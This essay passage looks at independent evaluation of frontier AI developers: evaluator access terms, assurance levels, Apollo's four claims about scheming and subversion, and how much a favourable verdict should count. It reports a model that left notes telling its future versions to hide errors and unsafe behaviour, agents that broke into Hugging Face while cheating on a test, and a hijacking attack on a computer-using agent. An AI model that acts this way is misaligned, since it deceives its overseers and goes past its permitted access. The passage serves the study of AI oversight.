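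Her findings will then start to go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw it automatically when a key assumption fails. If the plant's owners cut the night shift from two operators to one, Joan would know that a figure based on two had lapsed, without waiting for the next inspection.

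But somebody has to notice the change. Brundage and colleagues propose automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly and occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's attitude to safety, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. GovAI wants embedded assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. An assessor who visits for two weeks can't notice what changes after she leaves, however much she sees while she is there.

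### Four levels of assurance

No reviewer can check everything, so people who rely on her need to know how much she took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, to communicate this.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced models. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. Auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would rely on still fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything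 important. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

At the plant, an AAL-1 inspector might test a valve the owners handed her. At AAL-2, she would also read the maintenance records and ask who works at night. An AAL-4 inspector would find out whether the owners had fitted good valves just for her visit.

The scale is useful to exposed people because they can understand it without seeing secret evidence. Peter doesn't need to know chemistry to grasp that the inspector would not have noticed if the owners had lied to her. The danger is that a company will advertise the number as if it were a grade. An AAL-1 review that found no problems might sound like a certificate, even though a dishonest company could fool that kind of review most easily.

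### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a narrower approach, in which the developer makes a specific claim about safety and an evaluator inside the company tries to verify or falsify it. Apollo applies this to *scheming*, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they didn't intend. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before continuing to build more advanced models. Apollo uses "subversion" to mean attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, under control.

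1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model had reasoned about subversion, the company would have detected it.

The evidence for each claim is in a different part of the company. An evaluator needs the training records to check the claim about incentives, and the model itself to run her own tests. She needs the logs to check the claim about internal use, and she needs the monitoring systems and some way of trying to get past them to judge detection. Someone who could only question the finished model could examine the second claim and very little of the others.

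Training records can matter even when the finished model seems well behaved. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. A tester who examined the model only after training might not have known to look for this.

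The claims also depend on one another. A company that has never seen its model attempt subversion may just have a poor monitor. If a monitor catches one attempt in ten and the model makes five, the chance that the monitor misses all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The claim about internal use is therefore weak unless the claim about detection is true.

This method has an advantage over a general statement that a model is safe, because everyone can see what the evaluator tried to disprove. The third claim includes the word "never", so a single transcript could falsify it. Verifying it is much harder, because an evaluator would have to search all the records of internal use, and even then she could report only that she had found no counterexample.

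The method also addresses only the loss of human control, and Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point. All four claims could be true of a model that willingly helps a terrorist, since it would be doing what its user asked. But a person who read that an independent evaluator had verified all of a company's claims could easily assume that the evaluation covered other risks too.

### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

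By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to give outsiders access, on noticeably different terms. Anthropic gave six METR employees access in October. OpenAI signed agreements with its four outside assessors on 16 November. The clearest comparison is between METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
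| Access | Company computers, office space and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models, for agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company may hold back | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it can't share for technical reasons, because of security risks or to protect intellectual property |
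| Employees | May share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | OpenAI authorises them, and Apollo can suggest names |

Anthropic's terms are better for finding things nobody expected. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company wants its evaluators to be able to recognise when a test has failed, for example because a model only pretended to share its developers' aims. Evaluators can notice this much more easily by talking to the person who ran the test than by reading approved documents.

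Excluding these three categories still leaves gaps. Without customer data, METR will find it harder to tell how well the safeguards work on real users. Legal privilege protects confidential dealings with lawyers, so if a company asks its lawyers to lead an incident investigation, some of the most informative documents could be privileged. Excluding architecture, the model's internal design, could affect Apollo's fourth claim in particular. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, and whether a model reasons in writing depends partly on its design.

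Anthropic has an understandable reason for this last exclusion. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. METR's team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but also means the six can't ask most of their METR colleagues for a second opinion.

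Six people is also a small number. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit such a company. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of reading that employee-level access brings. His firm sells security services, but he is probably right about the workload. Anthropic's other evaluators see less. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing a single chapter of one risk report, according to Reuters.

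OpenAI divided the work among its four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. One will cover alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and the other will cover monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which directly checks whether the tests measure the danger. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings.

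According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and many AI researchers complained that the assessors didn't appear to have it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written then that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks their investigations will be valuable, but agrees that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

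OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded work to follow. It says it gave each assessor access based on what the evaluation needed, including source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible. It says this access will let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step.

Access according to need is reasonable when everyone knows what the question is. It works poorly for finding failures nobody anticipated, because an evaluator can't explain why she needs a document she doesn't know exists. The choice of interviewees raises the same difficulty. If Joan's employers had picked the workers for the inspector to talk to, they could have misled the inspector without telling anyone to lie, by picking only people from the day shift.

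The two companies also restrict information in different ways. Anthropic lists the categories of information it withholds, so Peter can learn in advance that METR did not see the model's architecture. OpenAI lists reasons for withholding information and judges case by case whether one applies. It agreed not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable, but a document can be both unfavourable and commercially valuable, and Apollo may be unable to tell why OpenAI withheld it.

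### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigated. At first they had only two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to get through about eight items a minute for eight hours a day, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to other AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses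 often left out key details or were wrong or overconfident.

Intermediaries will probably meet this problem more often. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive for a company to show an auditor directly. The auditor then couldn't check the summary against the original, whereas the investigators at OpenAI could at least read some of the material themselves. Chen and colleagues note more generally that the tools evaluators use for this work aren't foolproof and need evaluating too.

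A spot check would help, up to a point. Suppose people reread 200 randomly chosen items that the AI agents had dismissed as harmless and found no mistakes. They could then be 95% confident that the agents had wrongly dismissed fewer than about 1.5% of such items. If the agents had dismissed most of the 70,000, that would still allow for roughly 1,000 mistakes, which could include the most important message.

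More time would help too. Tom's Guide reports that METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Three people probably could not do all of that properly in six days. They found out a good deal about what the agents did, but had little time to find out why a company's training had produced agents that would do it.

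### Verifying a warhead without learning its design

Arms inspectors must assume that the other side may be cheating, which is the situation AAL-4 is meant for. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads must convince foreign inspectors that it is handing over real warheads instead of dummies, but it can't let them learn how a warhead works. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) adapts a solution from cryptography called a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

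For example, Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number, without telling him the number.

1. Each cup holds 60 marbles. Out of Bob's sight, Alice puts 40 marbles into each of two buckets.
2. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, and Alice empties them without letting him count.
3. Bob counts the marbles in each bucket and finds 100 in both.

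Bob now has some evidence that the cups matched, but he has learned nothing about the number, since he would have counted 100 whatever it was. Suppose Alice is cheating and the cups hold 60 and 50. Her best plan is to put 40 marbles in one bucket and 50 in the other and hope that Bob pairs them the right way round. Half the time he won't, and he will count 110 and 90. If they repeat the game with freshly filled buckets, the chance that she escapes detection *k* times in a row is

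(1/2)^*k*

which is less than one in a thousand after ten rounds.

In the nuclear version, one cup is a warhead that the inspectors already believe is real, and the other is the object they want to check. A machine fires neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors. Thicker or denser parts let fewer neutrons through, so the detectors would normally record an image of the design. To prevent this, the host country secretly preloads the detectors with the opposite of the image it expects. An inspector then chooses which bank of detectors goes behind which object. If the objects match, every detector ends up with about the same total and the image is blank. If someone has removed a part or replaced it with a different metal, a pattern appears.

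Glaser and colleagues tested the method only in computer simulations. In 2016, a team including two of them reported using it in a physical experiment to compare arrangements of metal cubes.

The method has several limits. It shows only that two objects match, and two dummies would also match, so the inspectors need one warhead they can trust to be real. They might choose one at random from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. The neutron measurement may also be unable to distinguish between different forms of uranium or plutonium, in which case the inspectors would need another kind of measurement. Both sides have to trust the detectors. An honest host also risks revealing part of the warhead's design if it loads the detectors wrongly.

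Such a check is attractive to exposed people because the inspector learns no secrets and so needs no security clearance. They could send anyone they liked, and a second person if they distrusted the first. This would remove most of the trouble over who chooses the intermediary.

Few questions about a hazard concern whether two things match. One that does is whether the model a developer runs is the one the evaluators tested, which the developer might show with a cryptographic proof. Cryptographers can already prove that a particular neural network produced a particular answer without revealing the network, though for large models this takes far more computing power than producing the answer. But someone has to read the evaluators' questions to judge whether they were the right ones to ask.

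## How much a favourable verdict should change belief

An inspector at Joan and Peter's plant might read every record and design her own tests, but be allowed to tell them only that she found no serious flaw. That is a *favourable verdict*, a public statement by an intermediary that it found no unacceptable risk or no breach. Even if premise 4 is true and she can find out the facts, Joan and Peter can't tell from the verdict alone whether she did, so they have to decide how much less worried it should make them.

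### One approval

How much an inspector's approval of a plant should change belief depends on four probabilities. Let *p* be the chance, before the inspection, that the plant has a serious flaw. An honest inspector finds a serious flaw, if there is one, with probability *d*, the detection rate, and wrongly objects to a sound plant with probability *a*, the false-alarm rate. The owners have captured the inspector with probability *c*, meaning that she will approve the plant whatever she finds.

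A flawed plant wins approval if the inspector is captured, or if she is honest and misses the flaw. The chance of this is

*x* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)

A sound plant wins approval if she is captured, or if she is honest and raises no false alarm. The chance of this is

*y* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence, then gives the chance that an approved plant is flawed:

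*px* / (*px* + (1 − *p*)*y*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 10%, *d* is 80% and *a* is 10%. Out of 1,000 such plants, 100 have a serious flaw. Honest inspectors would approve 20 of those and 810 of the 900 sound ones, so 20 of the 830 approved plants, or 2.4%, would be flawed. If there is a 50% chance of capture, the expected number of approved plants is 60 flawed and 855 sound, so 6.6% would be flawed. If capture is certain, all 1,000 plants pass and the chance of a flaw stays at 10%.

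Better technique does little to make up for likely capture. With *c* at 50%, an inspector who never missed a flaw when honest would lower the figure only from 6.6% to 5.5%. Keeping the original detection rate and cutting *c* to 10% would lower it to 3.3%.

Suspicion of capture doesn't weaken an unfavourable verdict, because a captured inspector would never object. An honest inspector would object to 80 of the flawed plants and 90 of the sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 47%.

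### A second inspector

A natural remedy is to hire a second inspector. If both approve and nobody can capture either, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.5%. If the owners may have captured each one separately, with a 50% chance each time, it falls to 4.2%. But if the same influence captures both or neither, perhaps because the owners chose them both for the same reason, it falls only to 6.0%, barely below the 6.6% after one inspector's approval.

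| All of them approve | Nobody can be captured | Each captured separately, 50% chance | All or none captured, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 2.4% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Two | 0.5% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Three | 0.1% | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| Ten | Under 0.001% | 0.1% | 7.6% |

In the last column, the third approval slightly lowers the probability that the plant is sound. Honest inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, and ten of them would all approve a sound plant only about 35% of the time. When all ten approve, it becomes more likely that they have been captured, and a captured inspector's approval is no evidence that the plant is sound.

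Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police identity parades. They assumed that half of all suspects are guilty and, based on experiments, that witnesses fail to pick out the culprit 48% of the time. If there was also a 1% chance that the police had run the parade so badly that nearly every witness would pick the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses could make guilt 95% certain. If that chance was one in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three. They also discuss the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 of its judges condemned him. They think the rule had a sound statistical basis, though they admit that judges who talk to each other don't fit the model exactly.

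OpenAI chose all four of its outside assessors, so whatever influenced one choice may have influenced the others. The assessors are also mostly studying different questions. Four favourable reports would therefore be much weaker evidence about any one danger than four separate inspections of it.

### Honest certificates with little in them

An honest inspector can still tell people almost nothing. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed why a certifier without competitors might choose to reveal so little. In his model, a seller knows exactly how good his product is, but buyers don't. The seller chooses whether to have it tested, and buyers can see his choice. If he has it tested, he can't hide the outcome. The certifier sets her fee and decides how much of what she learns to publish.

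Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. The certifier charges slightly less than $50 and certifies every product worth more than $0.

1. Buyers assume that a seller who refuses the test has a worthless product, so they will pay him nothing.
2. Every seller except the very worst therefore pays for a certificate.
3. Buyers learn almost nothing from a certificate that nearly everyone has, so they pay the average value, $50.

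Every certificate is true, but the certifier takes nearly all the money and buyers know about as much as they did before. Even the seller of a $100 product pays, since refusing would leave him with nothing. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. One plausible reason is that a rival who published exact values would attract the best sellers, making the ordinary certificate worth less to the rest.

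The result depends on what the seller knows. Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues (2020) point out in *How to Sell Hard Information* that if he knows no more than the buyers, his refusal proves nothing and the certifier earns nothing. But they show that a certifier can profit even from an uninformed seller if buyers can't see whether he was tested and he can hide a bad score. They conclude that a profitable certification industry isn't in itself evidence that its information makes anyone better off.

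Certifiers can do more good when sellers can improve what they sell. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier then gives sellers a reason to raise quality, though a weaker one than fully informed buyers would. A vague certificate doesn't prove that the certifier is greedy. According to *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, companies such as Underwriters Laboratories, which give products a pass or fail label, usually keep the exact test results confidential. In their model, even a certifier who wants to inform the public as well as possible uses broad grades, because more sellers then agree to a test.

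Peter is worse off than Lizzeri's buyers, who can refuse to buy. Competition among auditors is also less likely to help him. It works in Lizzeri's model because buyers pay more for a product with a good, precise certificate, but neighbours don't pay a plant's owners for a precise report. In Gujarat, dozens of audit firms competed, and factories looked for the lenient ones. More competition would help Peter only if somebody who wanted accuracy chose the auditor.

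He should at least ask what would have made the inspector refuse. If her standard is so low that she approves every sound plant and 95% of flawed ones, her approval lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 9.5%, however honest she is.

### Disagreement and past objections

Expert panels often worry that the public will trust them less if they disagree openly. The geneticists on the National Academy of Sciences' 1956 radiation study had this worry. Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines how they weighed the advantages of consensus against those of reporting their differences. The geneticists published an agreed position on matters such as how many mutations a given dose would probably cause, but withheld how much they disagreed about the uncertainty and about how to do the calculation. Beatty suggests that experts may do this to protect their standing, or because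 they think it is good for the public to hear one voice, as some parents think it is for children (Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes him on both).

Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that visible disagreement among experts on some questions can give outsiders a reason to trust them on the questions where they agree. He proves that this holds exactly when experts are more likely to disagree on other questions if their consensus is justified than if it isn't. He thinks this condition is usually met, because a group that accepts one claim too easily will probably accept others too easily. If three engineers agree that a plant's valves are sound but argue in public about its alarm, an outsider has some evidence that they don't automatically agree about everything.

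Dellsén's argument applies only when the disputed questions are in the same field as the agreed one, and other evidence can outweigh the effect. The engineers' disagreement about the alarm is also a reason to worry about the alarm.

An inspector's record matters for a similar reason. Suppose she has inspected ten other plants, each with the same 10% chance of a flaw, and approved them all. An honest inspector would do that about 16% of the time, and a captured one who approves everything would always do it. Assuming that either the whole industry has captured her or nobody has, someone who first put the chance of capture at 50% should now put it at 87%. Her approval of Joan's plant would then lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to only 9.1%. If she had made even one genuine objection among the ten, that would have ruled out this kind of capture, and her approval of Joan's plant would have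 lowered the chance of a flaw to 2.4%.

METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this claim. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model.

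A reviewer who approved everything would not have published this review. But a reviewer under pressure might criticise a company's reasoning and still endorse the conclusion the company cares about, so the review is better evidence of independence on details than on the final verdict. In November, METR found that Anthropic's public report understated how fast its AI research was accelerating. That is stronger evidence of independence, because the conclusion itself was unwelcome. METR's team also admitted some internal disagreement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

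A favourable verdict is weaker evidence if the company can hide unfavourable ones. Suppose the plant's owners hire four honest inspectors and publish one favourable verdict. If Joan doesn't know what the other three found, she should put the chance of a flaw at 6.2%, not 2.4%, because a flawed plant has a 59% chance of getting at least one approval out of four. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026) studies a related problem in economics, in which a certifier sells information in separate pieces so that the client can choose which ones to reveal.

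UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, while METR and a middle tier of evaluators don't. A favourable report from SecureBio would therefore deserve less weight than the same report from an equally skilled evaluator who was free to publish an unfavourable one.

### Estimating the chance of capture

All these calculations use *c*, and a sceptic could fairly object that nobody knows its value. The owners won't announce that they have captured the inspector, and she may not realise it herself.

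Joan can still reason about *c* without knowing its value. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) deals with witnesses of unknown reliability by treating every possible level of reliability as equally likely and averaging over them. For a single verdict, only the average value of *c* matters. If she considers all values from 0 to 100% equally likely, the average is 50% and the chance of a flaw after approval is 6.6%. Alternatively, if she would stay in her job as long as the chance of a flaw were below 5%, she needs to judge only whether *c* is below about 30%.

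She can also find out who chose and paid the inspector. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, which an outsider can often check. She can look for objections the inspector has raised in the past, and ask whether the inspector could have published one without permission.

Published reports sometimes contain signs that a verdict is unreliable. In Gujarat, the auditors' smoke readings clustered just under the legal limit, which a reader could have found suspicious without ever visiting a plant. If approved plants later turn out to be flawed as often as plants nobody inspected, the approvals were worthless, whether because of capture or incompetence. There may be no such record for a rare disaster or a new kind of AI model, although minor incidents after approval can provide a little evidence.

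This evidence will rarely produce a precise value for *c*, but it may be enough to distinguish 10% from 60%. In the example, that is the difference between a 3.3% and a 7.3% chance of a flaw. An honest risk-imposer has a reason to provide this evidence, because without it a cautious public will give even an honest verdict little weight.

### When a small chance is still too large

Sometimes the verdict itself contains a probability, such as a one in a million chance of a fatal leak each year. This figure assumes that the analysis behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem as

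P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

where *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound. They imagine a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and then a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the real probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

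Their assumed chance of error isn't pessimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some feared might destroy the Earth. It concludes that the upper limit on the risk mostly reflects the chance that the safety assessment is wrong.

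The correction matters much less when the reported risk is high. A second argument can also reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first.

Even when a low probability is correct, whether the risk is acceptable also depends on the size of the harm and the cost of preventing it. Suppose the plant's owners could replace the storage tanks for $100,000, which would remove any flaw, and that a flaw left in place would cause $10 million of harm. At a 2.4% chance of a flaw, the expected harm is about $240,000, so they should replace the tanks. At 0.5% it is roughly $50,000, so on cost alone they don't need to. If the harm would be $100 million, they should replace the tanks in both cases.

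In January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. Managers went ahead, and seven people died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the case to argue that when the possible harm is very large, even a small probability deserves serious attention. A critic could reply that this would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. The paper responds partly by considering who is raising the concern, and adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

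## What the intermediary can publish and what it can stop

Suppose the inspector at Joan and Peter's plant finds a crack in a storage tank, and the owners say everything about the tank is a trade secret. Premise 5 of the stand-in argument is that the intermediary can tell the exposed people what it finds, or act on it. The inspector may have any of four powers: to advise the owners in private, to publish what she found, to alert someone with authority over the managers (such as the company's board or a government department), or to halt the plant herself.

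These powers are listed from least to most restrictive for the owners, but a body can have a later power without an earlier one. American bank examiners, for example, can force a bank to change how it operates, but their ratings of the bank are confidential by law, so its customers never see them.

The power that exposed people need an intermediary to have depends on what they could do with a warning. Parents in St. George could have stopped buying fresh milk, so publication alone would have given their children some protection. Peter can't do much about a cracked tank except move house or complain, so he needs somebody to empty it.

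Private advice is quick, reveals nothing to attackers, and often works when the risk-imposer also wants the problem fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how testers at the American government's AI centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attack that combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI itself succeeded about half the time. OpenAI had good reason to want to learn this before a criminal did. The AEC's own experts also advised it privately about the dead sheep, but it had less reason to welcome the advice.

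### Committees that watch drug trials

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. A *data monitoring committee*, usually a few doctors and at least one statistician with no stake in the drug, is allowed to know. Every few months it reviews the results so far, including how many people in each group have died. It then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, but the decision belongs to the sponsor, the company or agency behind the trial.

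The results stay hidden from everyone else because early figures fluctuate. If researchers check a drug that has no effect five times as the data accumulate, each time using the usual standard that chance alone would meet 5% of the time, they have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm or false success. Committees therefore normally agree before the trial starts how strong the evidence must be at each check. Under a common rule for five checks, the first requires a difference that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials, and the last requires one that chance would produce about once in 24. Committees are usually willing to act on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

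A safety evaluator could do the same by agreeing with the plant's owners in advance on what kind of crack would justify emptying the tank. The owners would then find it harder to argue later that such a crack is harmless.

In the Women's Health Initiative, an American study, researchers gave 16,608 postmenopausal women either combined hormone pills or a placebo. In 2000 and 2001, the trial's monitoring board had them tell the women that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots had increased among those taking hormones, and that the trial was continuing because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. In May 2002 the board recommended stopping because breast cancers had crossed the limit set in advance, with about eight extra cases a year for every 10,000 women on the pills. The sponsor, a government institute, agreed, and the women learned of the decision in July.

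The board warned the women in 2000 without giving them the interim figures. But the warning was useful because any woman who disliked it could stop taking the pills right away. The women had also volunteered for the trial. An equally careful letter from a committee watching the plant would leave Peter exposed to the risk, because he would still live next to the tank.

Monitoring committees occasionally have to take their concerns about a sponsor to public authorities. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring board, which had seen newer data, wrote to the company and to government agencies that the announcement relied on outdated information and might mislead people. A federal research institute made the board's concern public within hours, and two days later the company gave a figure of 76%. The correction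 was small, but the episode shows that a confidential body can stop a risk-imposer from misdescribing secret results if a public authority takes its concerns seriously.

### A safety board for nuclear weapons plants

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the plants where the Department of Energy makes and stores nuclear weapons and their materials. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. They and their staff can see classified work, but they can't fine anyone or shut anything down.

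They have an unusually well-designed power to recommend, which works roughly as follows.

1. The board sends the energy secretary a recommendation and publishes it, leaving out anything classified.
2. The secretary must accept or reject it in writing, and the public can read the answer.
3. If the secretary rejects it, the board can repeat it, and the secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress.
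4. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, its recommendation goes to the president, who decides.

In 2019, for example, the board published a recommendation about Pantex, the plant in Texas where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The board warned that the plant lacked adequate controls for some possible accidents with very serious consequences. People in nearby Amarillo could read this and write to their congressman about it without learning how a warhead works.

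The board can advise, publish and issue alerts, and the secretary can reject its advice only in public. This is much better for the exposed people than a confidential memo, but it isn't the same as the power to halt work. A secretary who doesn't mind the embarrassment can still refuse, and both the secretary and the president want the weapons.

The board also needs access to facilities and information before it can recommend anything. In May 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed what its staff and contractors should give the board. The order excluded facilities the department thought posed no danger beyond the site fence, left workers inside the fence out of its definition of the public, and let officials withhold documents they were still deliberating on. The board objected and held public hearings. In December 2019 Congress changed the law to strengthen the board's right of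 access and to make clear that the public includes workers, and the department replaced its order the following year.

The dispute took about a year and a half to settle, but the board won because its access came from a statute that legislators could amend. New Mexico's Environmental Evaluation Group depended on money from the same department and had no such protection when the payments stopped. An AI evaluator whose access comes from a contract is closer to the New Mexico group's position than to the board's.

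### Negotiating what AI evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But in the negotiations that followed, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that on 5 October the companies were still seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

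Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

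These replies don't really contradict the reporters' sources. A company that decides what is confidential and can remove it from a report controls much of the report, even without approving the full text. Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, but some of the remedies under discussion would make evaluators less useful to the public. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators, which would make it harder for anyone to tell an evaluator something awkward. Another was to bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. They would then be unable to notice that two companies had the same problem, whereas al-Libi's special advocate was able to notice differences between the disclosures in two cases.

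Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. They divide evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. The upper two don't, though Reuters reports that Anthropic can still require redactions. METR, the nonprofit in the top tier, is allowed to publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed. OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research came a month later.

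| Arrangement | Can the company block publication? | What it can remove | What the evaluator can say about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | Yes | Anything, by withholding approval | What Anthropic approves |
| METR at Anthropic (top tier) | No | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whether it thinks they were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | No | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

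METR's right to comment is useful even though Anthropic can still insist on a removal. If METR wrote that Anthropic had removed two paragraphs as "architecture" and that METR thought neither was about architecture, a journalist or a senator could ask about them. The right works through embarrassment, as the nuclear board's recommendations do.

The third column shows a weak point in Apollo's terms. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes. But it may ask Apollo to remove the evidence for a conclusion and leave the conclusion in. If Apollo reported that training had rewarded a model for undermining its safeguards but couldn't publish the evidence, OpenAI could disagree, and readers would have to choose whom to believe.

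If OpenAI declines to attest to something an employee told Apollo, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a clever term, since readers may draw their own conclusions from a refusal. But a refusal is informative only if the company usually agrees, because a company whose lawyers refuse to sign anything will decline to attest to harmless facts too.

### Redactions in practice

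Evaluators have tried several ways of telling readers what has been left out of a report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written after the Hugging Face attack, opens with a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. This is a good method because it reveals no secrets. Readers still have to trust the evaluators' judgement of what is important, but they have to trust them for the rest of the report anyway.

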